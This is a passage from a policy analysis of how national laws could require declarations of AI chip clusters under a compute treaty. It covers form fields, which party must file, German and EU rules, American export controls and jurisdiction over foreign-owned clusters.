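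Planned capacity is harder to write rules for. If operators report only what they have, the treaty body learns of a new cluster after it starts running. If they must report every plan, the register fills up with data centers that are never built, and companies have to disclose strategies they may still change. Chemical plants already report both actual and planned activity. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also covers the production and other activities that plants expected in 2026. For chips, a signed purchase order would be a reasonable test of whether a plan must be reported. It commits the buyer, it usually comes months before delivery, and the seller holds a copy.

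### What goes on the form

A national authority would need somewhat more information than the draft treaty's register contains, and much more than Biden's order required, because it has to know whom to contact and whether the figures are plausible.

| Field | What the form for Hall A would contain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Street address, hall and coordinates | Lets inspectors find the chips and officials see what else is on the site |
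| Owner | The cloud provider and its ultimate parent | Allows officials to add up one group's clusters |
| Operator | The company whose staff run the machines, with a contact available at any hour | Identifies who can answer questions and open the doors |
| Chip type and count | Each model, its TPP and the quantity | Gives the total capacity and tells inspectors what to count |
| Serial numbers | One for each chip, with its rack | Reveals chips that are missing, undeclared or declared twice |
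| Interconnect | Speeds between servers and on lines leaving the building | Shows whether the chips could train one model, alone or with another site |
| Power | Maximum and average demand | Provides a rough check on the chip count |
| Planned changes | Chips on order, removals and transfers | Warns the treaty body before capacity grows or moves |

The same company owns and operates Hall A, but a lender or leasing firm often owns the chips that a cloud provider runs. The form should include both names even where the law requires only one of them to file. The chip type matters because an inspector can count only physical chips, and Hall A's 16,000 H100-equivalents could be 16,000 H100s or about 6,300 Blackwell chips.

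Serial numbers are the most tedious field to complete, but probably the most useful. Suppose Hall A's owner left 2,000 of its 16,000 chips off the form. An inspector who picked 30 chips at random from the racks and looked each one up in the register would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared chip, since the chance of missing every time is 0.875<sup>30</sup>, or less than 2 percent. The check would take an hour or two and wouldn't require a full count. It works only if the 2,000 chips are in the part of the building the inspector can reach.

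Power use is a less precise check. Hall A's servers draw about 20.4 megawatts at full load, and if cooling and electrical losses add a quarter, the meter should show about 25.5 megawatts. Leaving 2,000 chips out of the declaration would lower the expected figure by about 3 megawatts. An official might notice a gap of that size, but cooler weather or a quiet month could also explain it.

The interconnect field is the best indication of what a cluster could do, because training with 2025 algorithms requires much faster links between chips than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible control based on this difference, in which groups of 128 chips have fast internal links but external links too slow for training. The treaty body could not tell from a chip count alone whether a site fits that pattern.

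### Keeping hardware apart from its use

All of these fields describe equipment. Hardware changes slowly, the operator knows what is installed, and an inspector can confirm it by looking. Who rents the chips and what they do with them would be better reported on a separate form with its own legal basis, because that information can change by the hour and may belong to a customer who has promised its own clients secrecy.

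The draft treaty also separates chip reporting from training reporting. Its chip register does not list customers or workloads. A different article requires a state to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it begins, including the training code and data, which are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets. If a national law put both on one form, a court that objected to the questions about training could suspend the chip count as well.

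Information about hardware cannot always be separated cleanly from information about use. The developer that rents 4,000 of Hall A's chips may have exclusive use of them for three years, with its own software and its own staff giving instructions. For the treaty's purposes, that developer controls a cluster 250 times the threshold, but a form that names only the cloud provider would not show this. The hardware form could include the size of any block of chips reserved for one customer for more than, say, six months, without naming the customer. Officials who wanted the name would have to request it under the stricter rules for information about use.

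### Keeping the law in step with the treaty

Any threshold in the statute will probably need to change, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues think it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. At that level, writing "8 or more" instead of "more than 8" would extend the reporting requirement to every business in the country with a single eight-chip server in its office.

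National laws can be slow to follow a change in a treaty's lists. The 2019 change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists bound every state party from June 7, 2020. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), only 82 of the 193 had implemented it by July 31, 2025, and another 12 were amending their laws. The other 99 had not reported doing either, though some may have acted without telling the OPCW, and some had no chemical weapons law to amend. Among Western states, 21 had implemented the change and 6 were among the 99, while in Africa the figures were 13 and 38.

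In a preliminary review of national laws, the OPCW found at least four ways of referring to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals. Each has an equivalent for a compute threshold.

- Some states copy the lists into the statute itself. A compute law of this kind would be clear and hard to weaken, but the legislature would have to vote on every change.
- Others put them in regulations or administrative directives, which a ministry can amend in weeks if it chooses to.
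- A third method is to add them to an existing national control list, such as the one for goods with both civil and military uses. Export officials already work with TPP, but their lists also follow trade policy. The United States issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.
- The remaining states refer directly to the treaty's annex. A change can then take effect at home on the day it takes effect abroad, provided the statute refers to the annex "as amended from time to time" and not as it stood when the legislature voted.

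Direct reference should in principle be the fastest method, but the OPCW's total of 82 doesn't show by how much, because it combines states that amended their laws with states where the change applied automatically. Direct reference also isn't available everywhere. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as enforceable law, partly because letting an international body make domestic law would raise serious constitutional questions. A company facing a fine could make the same argument about a threshold that Congress had never seen.

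Regulations with a statutory deadline are therefore the better choice for the United States. The act could set a starting threshold and give the Commerce Department 30 days to adopt any change the treaty body makes. Biden's order similarly set provisional numbers that applied until the department defined its own. The department can move quickly. Its November 2026 export rule took effect on the day of publication, with public comments to come afterwards.

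Under the draft treaty's emergency procedure, the head of its technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. Even 30 days would be too slow for this procedure, because small businesses might learn that they had to file just as the duty ended. A national law could instead forbid newly covered owners to move, sell or combine their chips during those 30 days, and require a declaration only if the change became permanent. Each declaration should also state which version of the threshold the operator applied. Otherwise, if one country still used 16 and its neighbor had moved to 8, the treaty body could mistake a difference in law for a difference in the number of clusters.

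## Deciding who must file: landlords, cloud providers or tenants

A company that owns its building and every chip in it can complete the declaration form from its own records. When several companies share a building, each has only part of the required information, so the law has to specify which of them must file.

The landlord knows the floor space, the power use and the tenants' names. The chip owner has invoices that list models and serial numbers. The cloud provider knows its customers and how many chips each one has, because it bills them. Only the customer knows in detail what the chips are working on.

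### Five ways to house and own a cluster

| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Who runs the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own building | A cloud provider or AI developer | The same company | The same company |
| Leased building | A property company | The company leasing the building | The company leasing the building |
| Colocation | A landlord | Each tenant | Each tenant |
| Resold capacity | Any of the above | A cloud provider | The same provider, while a reseller deals with the customers |
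| Financing vehicle | Any of the above | A company created to own chips and borrow against them | The cloud provider that leases the chips |

A colocation landlord usually meters each tenant's power, but the tenant of a whole building may buy electricity directly from the utility, so the landlord never sees the bill. A company that resells cloud capacity knows its customers but owns no machines. If the reseller and the provider it buys from both declare the same 1,000 chips, the state will report 2,000.

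A financing vehicle may have no employees. Its lenders want a list of serial numbers because the chips are their collateral, but they may not know which rack each chip is in at the moment. Under accounting rules, the chips may count as assets of the cloud provider that leases them, even though the vehicle holds legal title. If a law required "the owner" to file, the vehicle and the cloud provider could each argue that the other had to.

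The line between landlords and cloud providers is also shifting. *Strategic AI infrastructure* (2025), from the law firm Clifford Chance, describes a move from selling space and power to selling results, with contracts that increasingly measure GPU hours, the time a customer uses an AI chip. A landlord that buys chips and sells GPU hours has become a cloud provider. A statute should therefore define each role by what the company controls, such as the building or the machines, rather than by what it calls itself.

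### Four rules applied to the example campus

Suppose one landlord owns the whole example campus, leases Hall A to the cloud provider and sells colocation in Hall B. Suppose also that the law uses the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s and counts all the chips on a site. The law could then assign the duty to file in at least four ways.

| Rule | Who files, and for what | Filings per round | H100-equivalents the authority sees |
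|---|---|---|---|
| The chip owner files | Cloud provider: 16,000. Each tenant: 8, if it learns that the site is above the threshold | 1 to 21 | 16,000 to 16,160 |
| The site operator files for everything | Landlord: 16,160, using figures from 21 occupants | 1 | 16,160, if every occupant tells the truth |
| Each company files what it knows | Landlord: power use and a list of occupants. Cloud provider: 16,000. Each tenant: 8. AI developer: the 4,000 it rents | 23 | 16,160 after matching, or 20,160 if officials count the developer's chips twice |
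| The landlord is liable unless it names another company | Landlord: 160 in Hall B, and a notice naming the cloud provider. Cloud provider: 16,000 | 2 | 16,160 |

Making the chip owner file produces the best data on Hall A, because the serial numbers come from the company that bought the chips. The duty also follows a chip when it moves, which suits Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips rather than buildings. Each chip has one legal owner, so double counting should be rare. But no tenant in Hall B knows what the others have installed, so all 20 could honestly file nothing. Owners can also avoid the duty fairly easily by selling the chips to a financing vehicle abroad, which changes who must file overnight while the machines stay where they are.

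A site operator's filing covers everyone in the building, and a building is hard to hide. This rule makes the least work for the national authority, which receives four filings a year from the campus under a 90-day cycle, although the landlord has to collect 21 sets of figures each time. The landlord can check small tenants quite well. If a tenant in Hall B declares one server but installs three, it will draw about 31 kilowatts instead of about 10. In Hall A, two extra servers would add only 0.1 percent to the load, and the landlord would not notice. Double counting is unlikely unless two companies both qualify as the operator, for example when a property company leases a hall to a colocation business that rents out cages inside it.

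Evasion is hardest when every company files, because a cloud provider that hides chips must also persuade the landlord to hide the power those chips use. But officials would then receive 92 filings a year from a campus where one company owns 99 percent of the chips. They would also have to work out that the landlord's "Hall A" and the provider's "West Region 2" are the same place. A common site number would solve that problem, and serial numbers would keep officials from counting the developer's 4,000 chips twice.

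The default rule resembles British traffic law, under which the registered keeper of a speeding car must tell the police who was driving. Someone is always responsible. Here it is the landlord, which cannot move its building, and this is especially useful when the cloud provider is foreign. The landlord would name the provider for Hall A and probably file for Hall B itself, since collecting short answers from 20 tenants is easier than getting them all to accept a legal duty. A landlord might try to escape the duty by naming a shell company. The law could prevent this by releasing the landlord only when the named company controls the machines and has confirmed to the national authority that it will file. A company that has accepted the duty should not be able to pass it on.

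The default rule looks best for most buildings, with two additions. The landlord should also report the building's power use and list its occupants, because otherwise the authority has to rely solely on the provider's count of the chips in Hall A. Each corporate group should also file for itself if its chips exceed the threshold across all its sites, because no landlord would declare a company that kept one server in each of 50 offices.

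### How Germany divides the duty

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 addresses the same split between buildings and machines. *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) presents the act alongside a ministry's April draft amendment. Under the act, a data-center operator is a company that owns the data center or its colocation space, or has comparable rights to use it. An IT operator owns, or has comparable rights to, equipment with a connected load of at least 50 kilowatts in another company's data center.

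The phrase "comparable rights" is useful in a compute law because it covers a cloud provider that leases chips from a financing vehicle. But when the definition is applied to buildings, it can be unclear who the operator is, because the provider that leases all of Hall A could have rights comparable to the landlord's.

Both kinds of operator must set up an energy or environmental management system and continuously measure the power use of their main equipment. Section 13, on reporting, mentions both in its heading, but its text requires only the data-center operator to send annual figures to the federal government, which keeps them in a register.

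The landlord of the example campus would therefore report. If the cloud provider counted as an IT operator, it would need its own management system but would not have to report annually. A tenant in Hall B would have neither duty, because its server draws only about 10 kilowatts. The tenant could install four such servers, with 32 H100s, and stay below 50 kilowatts while holding twice the draft treaty's threshold. An electrical minimum that is sensible for energy policy would be too high for that treaty.

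Section 15 of the act also requires a data center's operator to tell its customers each year how much energy they used, whereas a landlord that has to file needs information from its customers. The April draft would delete this section and require IT operators to cooperate with the data-center operator's report. It would also remove the 50-kilowatt minimum, so all 20 tenants in Hall B would have to cooperate. This one-sentence duty is close to what a compute law needs, but it specifies neither a deadline nor the data a tenant must provide, so a tenant could answer "one server" and claim to have cooperated.

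The German internet industry association eco objected that covering IT operators in general goes beyond EU law. The EU's energy efficiency directive requires "owners and operators" of data centers to report, and it has no separate category for companies that keep servers in someone else's building. Yet the figures they must report include the amount of data stored and processed on site, which a colocation landlord can learn only from its tenants. An EU compute regulation should include this category from the start, because a landlord is even less able to work out the serial numbers of its tenants' hardware on its own.

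The amendment has moved slowly. The government submitted its bill to the Bundestag, the lower house, in September (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Energieeffizienzgesetzes vor*, 2026). The changes were still a plan on October 23. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) criticizes them for loosening the efficiency rules to suit large technology companies.

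### Cloud providers as intermediaries

A hardware declaration does not have to name the customers who rent the hardware. If a government also wants those names, the cloud provider is the obvious company to ask. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

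Heim and colleagues argue that a regulator can reach many AI developers through a small number of cloud providers, far fewer than the number of banks that have to check their customers. The most advanced AI needs data centers with tens of thousands of chips, which are so expensive to build that many developers rent the capacity. The providers also have much of the information already. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what the customer trained the model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

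Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers: protecting models and hardware from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Only record keeping is directly relevant to a declaration. They suggest that in many cases a provider should keep the information and hand it over only when the authorities use an existing legal power, such as a warrant, though reporting without a request might be appropriate for a large training run. The distinction between keeping records and reporting them fits a law with separate forms for hardware and use. Hall A's provider would declare its 16,000 chips every 90 days but keep the developer's name in its own files until an official had legal grounds to ask for it.

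### The American customer-identification rules

The United States has come close to requiring such records. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a rule that the Commerce Department proposed on January 29, 2024. It would require American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out basic computing, and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the identity checks with those in other industries, which help companies detect fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism.

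If Hall A's provider were American, it would have to verify the identity of the developer renting 4,000 chips only if that developer were foreign. The rule would probably not cover Hall B's landlord, because it sells space and power to tenants who bring their own computers. So even if finalized, this rule would produce a list of some customers but no count of chips.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final version. The proposed requirement to report large training runs was based on President Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked. The proposed identity checks kept their legal basis because they were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

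American export licensing has since added similar checks. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review of a license to sell Nvidia's H200 or a comparable chip to China must certify that the recipient will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The exporter must also list any remote users that are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The bureau estimates that the standard license application takes 29.7 minutes to complete, which seems plausible for filling in the form but not for finding out who will use the chips remotely.

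The November 2026 export rule on remote access, by contrast, applies only if the exporter, or a company that later transfers the chips, has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule can also apply to a later change of use, whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. A compute law should do the same, because chips change hands. But it should not make the duty to declare depend on knowledge, since a landlord could then avoid filing by never asking what its tenants had installed.

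### Objections to relying on cloud providers

A customer may not want its provider to keep detailed records for the government about its work. Heim and colleagues answer that their proposal concerns a few companies doing very large jobs, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This answer is reasonable at the scale they have in mind but much weaker at 16 H100s, where the customers could include hospitals, universities and small charities. A national law could keep the low threshold for hardware and require customer records only above a much higher one, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents reserved for a single customer.

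The 2024 proposal also shows how quickly the burden on providers can grow. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's identification program and a definition of cloud services broad enough to include companies that only translate website names into network addresses. The trade group i2Coalition told Commerce in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members, which include cloud providers and data centers, were small or medium-sized businesses. A large provider can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of customers, but a small one may have to raise its prices or leave the market. Declaring hardware should cost much less, because it requires no identity checks and the provider already needs an inventory to run its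 business.

That difference in cost could strengthen the largest providers, which already have considerable market power. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American and British competition authorities were investigating the industry at the time. They expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition because it covers only providers capable of large-scale AI work and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. As with privacy, that reasoning does not apply to a treaty that covers $500,000 worth of chips.

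Some providers also compete with their customers. Google rents computing to AI developers and builds its own models, so a duty to monitor customers would require it to collect information about its rivals. It already has much of this information for billing, but the law would give it a reason to collect more and keep it longer. Restricting these records to the provider's compliance staff would help, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether the provider followed the restriction.

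When a company trains models on its own chips, there is no intermediary. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape reporting by calling the work internal use. The law can make it declare its hardware like any other operator, but the authority would have no second company's records to check the declaration against. It would have to rely more on power data, chip-sales records and inspections for the companies that do the largest training runs.

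### Terms the law should add to contracts

Whichever company files will need information from others, and its contracts may give it no right to ask for it. A landlord could hardly renegotiate 21 contracts within the draft treaty's 120 days. The statute should therefore imply certain terms, making them part of every relevant contract even if the parties did not write them in. These terms should apply to existing and new contracts, and the parties should not be able to waive them.

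- A tenant must give the landlord the models, quantities and serial numbers of its AI chips at least 14 days before each filing date. If it does not want the landlord to see them, it may send them directly to the national authority.
- A tenant must notify the landlord before it installs, removes or replaces AI chips.
- A landlord may look inside the racks, with the tenant's staff present, if the power meter and the declared number of chips disagree by more than a set margin.
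- A financing vehicle must give the serial numbers to the company that leases its chips. A lender that repossesses chips must tell the authority before moving them.
- A reseller must record how much capacity each customer has and bind any further reseller to do the same.
- A confidentiality clause cannot prevent a truthful filing, and a company that files truthfully does not breach its contract.

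A landlord with no right to inspect its tenants' racks would be liable for figures it could not verify. It should have a defense if it requested the information on time, compared the answer with its meter readings and reported any tenant that refused to provide it. Otherwise, landlords might refuse to house AI chips to avoid liability.

Drafters can build on wording in some existing contracts. Clifford Chance reports that data-center operators in Asia and the Pacific often put export-control clauses in their supply contracts and promise customers timely notice of supply problems. Their customer contracts may also allow them to substitute one technology for another. Under such a clause, a cloud provider could replace 1,000 H100s with 1,000 Blackwell chips and add about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Replacing chips should therefore trigger the duty to notify even when the number of chips stays the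 same.

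## Reaching foreign-owned operators and clusters abroad

A reporting law is useful only against companies that the state has a right to regulate and some means of punishing. The two main grounds for that right in international law are territorial jurisdiction, which covers conduct by anyone within the state's borders, and nationality jurisdiction, which covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. The state where Hall A stands can therefore claim territorial jurisdiction over the foreign cloud provider that owns it, and the provider's home state may be able to claim nationality jurisdiction.

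International law gives a state more freedom to make rules about activity abroad than to enforce them there. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when he reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could prosecute him, but added that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. By the same reasoning, a government may order a company at home to report a cluster overseas, but it can't send an official to count the chips unless the host country agrees.

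### Foreign-owned clusters on home soil

The state where a cluster stands is in the stronger position because it can enter the building with a warrant, fine the owner and, if the owner doesn't pay, seize the chips. Foreign ownership changes little. The International Court of Justice (1970) held in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment that a state that admits foreign investment must give it the protection of the law, but that this obligation is "neither absolute nor unqualified". Investment and trade agreements often forbid a state to treat foreign companies worse than its own, so the reporting law should set the same forms, deadlines and penalties for both.

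The remaining problems are mostly practical. The provider may have no office in the country, and its inventory may be on a server at headquarters. Making the landlord liable by default can partly solve these problems. The law could also bind the hall's local managers, as the Euratom rules do at foreign-controlled nuclear sites. A government could withhold a new hall's grid connection until the owner names someone in the country to answer for its declarations.

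A host state may lack legal authority over some servers on its territory. Estonia keeps backup copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data center, under a 2017 agreement that protects the servers much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centers in the kingdom under foreign law. If a 16,000-chip hall had that status, the host could promise to declare it but have no right to ask for the serial numbers. A state joining a compute treaty should therefore ensure that any such agreement it signs preserves its right to collect declarations.

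### Which state a subsidiary belongs to

Clusters abroad raise a harder question because large companies usually work through subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. The leading international case on this separation is *Barcelona Traction*, heard by the International Court of Justice. Barcelona Traction was a holding company, incorporated in Toronto in 1911, that supplied electricity in Catalonia through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who, according to Belgium, owned most of the shares.

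The International Court of Justice ruled against Belgium. It applied the traditional rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, so only Canada could bring the claim. Belgium had argued that the shareholders were the reality behind the company and that harm to one was harm to the other. The Court answered that a company has an independent existence for as long as it exists, even if it is only a means for its owners to make money.

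Suppose a Malaysian company owns Hall A, in Malaysia, and a Canadian parent wholly owns that company. Under the Court's test, the hall's owner is Malaysian, and Canada could not treat it as a Canadian company merely because Canadians own it. But Canada can order the parent to report what it knows about the hall and what it can learn by asking the subsidiary's board, which it appoints. If the Canadian company had instead opened a branch, with no separate legal existence, it would own the chips itself, and Canada's claim would be as direct as Malaysia's.

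The case is a limited guide because it decided which state may sue on a company's behalf, not which state may regulate the company, and governments have often claimed wider powers to regulate. The Court also accepted that judges may "lift the corporate veil", or disregard the separation between a company and its owners, in exceptional cases, for example to prevent the evasion of legal obligations. A parent company that moved its chips into a new foreign subsidiary the week before a filing deadline would be a good candidate for this exception.

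### What Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of jurisdiction, but unevenly. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures* gives the text of Article VII, which has three provisions on how far national law must reach.

- Paragraph 1(a) covers people and companies ("natural and legal persons") anywhere on the state's territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction. A foreign-owned factory falls under it in the same way as a local one.
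- Paragraph 1(b) covers "any place under its control", which would include occupied territory and probably some military bases abroad. The state must not permit prohibited activity there, whoever carries it out.
- Paragraph 1(c) extends the state's criminal law to activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". It does not mention companies.

Suppose a chemical company from a state party built a nerve-agent plant in a country outside the convention. Under 1(c), the company's home state would have to make the work a crime for any of its citizens who took part, such as an engineer or a director. It would not have to make the company itself liable, but it could, because the convention sets a minimum. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act extends liability for such work abroad to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, but not to their foreign subsidiaries.

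The convention's reporting duties follow territory too. Article VI requires states to regulate chemicals within their territory or anywhere under their jurisdiction or control, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organization that helps governments write such laws. The OPCW's checklist for legislators calls for mandatory reporting by "natural and legal persons", so the duty clearly covers companies, but only for plants in places the state governs. For example, a German manufacturer with a plant in India reports that plant to the Indian government.

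This works fairly well for chemicals because nearly every country has joined the convention. An AI treaty would probably start with far fewer members. If it copied Article VII, a company from a state party could build a 16,000-chip cluster in a country that had not joined, and no government would have a duty to declare it. Applying 1(c) to staff who are nationals of the state party would not help much, because an individual technician is a poor source for a register of 16,000 serial numbers. The treaty would also have to require each state party to obtain declarations from companies incorporated under its law, covering their own clusters abroad and those of the subsidiaries they control.

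The phrase "jurisdiction or control" would still be worth keeping because it covers clusters on overseas army bases and ships. It would also cover chips in orbit, which is outside any state's territory, because under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip in November 2025.

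### The American rule of November 2026

The United States makes the strongest current claim of authority over data centers abroad, and does so without a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export-control rule that took effect on November 19, mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American-designed chips in third countries. The Commerce Department issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

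Earlier American controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this applies even if the buyer is in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy 4,000 chips for its Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent them from a Malaysian data center.

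The new rule closes much of that gap. Suppose the developer renting 4,000 H100-equivalents in Hall A is a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Its share is about 63 million TPP, well over the rule's limit of 12 million, so four provisions matter.

Anyone who knows that the hall will serve this customer above the limit needs a license to export, re-export or transfer covered chips there. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

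If the developer signs its contract as a new customer when the chips are already in Malaysia, the hall's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the license. This applies even if none of them is American, and even though the chips have not moved.

A data center that was already serving such a customer before the rule was published has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions".

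If an owner rented the developer 500 H100-equivalents in each of two halls, each hall would provide about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the halls were linked, the total would be 15.8 million and the owner would need a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves such customers separate from the rest.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It requires everyone else to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. That is a lot of work for a colocation business in Kuala Lumpur with a few dozen employees, whose customers may be owned through several layers of investment funds.

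Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a license because the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without this license if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files reports. Hall A, which has a Canadian parent, would need a license to receive new chips. If its parent were American, it would not need one, but the supplier would have to report the shipment and the separate limit on renting to Chinese-owned customers would still apply.

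This exemption contains the rule's closest equivalent to a declaration. It gives the US government information about chips sent to American-owned data centers in five countries, in exchange for easier trade. But the party moving the chips files the reports, so they go out of date as other sales records do.

### Jurisdiction that follows the chip

The United States bases its claim over Hall A on the chips, since the hall's Malaysian owner is neither an American company nor on American soil. Under the foreign direct product rule, part of the US export regulations, an item made abroad can be subject to American control if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced AI chips meet that description. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this control worldwide and removes the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of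 American content. A server assembled in Taiwan is still covered if it contains covered chips.

Most states that might join a compute treaty have no comparable technology to control. The Netherlands has some leverage through ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold other important parts of the supply chain. But if Chile or Kenya copied the American rule word for word, a data center in Malaysia could ignore it without consequence. The American threat works because a data center that loses access to new chips soon falls behind its competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, through measures such as import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. That threat matters most to hub states, small countries that host far more data-center capacity than their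 economies would suggest. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after the bureau announced it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Foreign governments have resisted this kind of claim before. In December 1981, in response to repression in Poland, the Reagan administration restricted sales of equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The controls were meant to stop both American firms and foreign firms using American goods, according to *Dresser Industries*, a law-review note on the episode. On June 22, 1982, the Commerce Department extended them to more exports and re-exports, including those of American companies' European subsidiaries. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), published in Washington that August under the title *EC Calls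 for Withdrawal of U.S. Pipeline Sanctions* (1982), called the changes "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction which are unlawful under international law".

France went further and ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The subsidiary obeyed, and the United States cut it off from American exports. In September a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver its equipment despite the embargo. The judge cited *Barcelona Traction* and reasoned that a company incorporated in the Netherlands was Dutch. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

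A reporting duty should provoke less anger than an embargo, since the host loses no exports or jobs. Chip makers in states parties could support the duty by adding a clause to their sales contracts that requires the buyer to declare the chips wherever it installs them and to pass the same requirement on to any later buyer. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), sales and licenses of American technology abroad had to include a similar clause from the early 1950s, in which the buyer promised to follow American rules on resale. The chip clause would reach countries outside the treaty, but not data centers that bought their chips from a maker outside it, and a seller may be reluctant to sue a good customer over a missing form.

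### One European regulator for each company

The EU has taken a different approach in NIS2, its 2022 network-security directive, which covers cloud providers and companies that offer data-center services to others. A provider with sites in a dozen member states could face a dozen regulators, so Article 26 places it under the member state where it has its main establishment. This is normally where the company mostly makes its decisions about cybersecurity risk. If that is unclear or outside the EU, the main establishment is where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees in the EU.

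If Hall A stood near Amsterdam and its Canadian owner ran cybersecurity for Europe from Dublin, Ireland would supervise the company, and the Dutch authority would act on the hall mainly when Ireland asked for help. This makes sense for cybersecurity, where a company usually has one policy for all its sites. It works badly for a chip register, because the Netherlands would have to declare the hall to the treaty body while Ireland supervised its operator. A company could also choose its regulator by moving a few managers. If an AI law used the main-establishment rule at all, it should apply it only to information about the whole corporate group, such as its ownership and its list of sites.

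The directive's rule for companies without a European office would transfer better. A provider that is not established in the EU but offers covered services there must appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves, and comes under that state's jurisdiction. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it. An AI law could require every foreign owner of a covered cluster to appoint a representative in the country where the chips are, with authority to sign declarations and accept legal papers. The representative should have access to the inventory and not be just a mailbox company, and the owner should remain liable for what the representative files.

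Unlike the American rule, this method does not require control of technology. It relies on companies wanting access to a market of about 450 million people, so a smaller state has less leverage. But a company that has already built a data center has tens or hundreds of millions of dollars invested in the host country, so even a small state can insist that the company appoint a representative.

### When two governments give opposite orders

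If Malaysia declared Hall A because it stands there, and Canada declared it because a Canadian company owns it, the treaty body would count 32,000 H100-equivalents where there are 16,000. Officials could match serial numbers to find the duplicates, but counting every chip only where it is installed would be simpler. Canada would pass on the Canadian parent company's figures under a separate heading, and the treaty body would use them for comparison but leave them out of the total.

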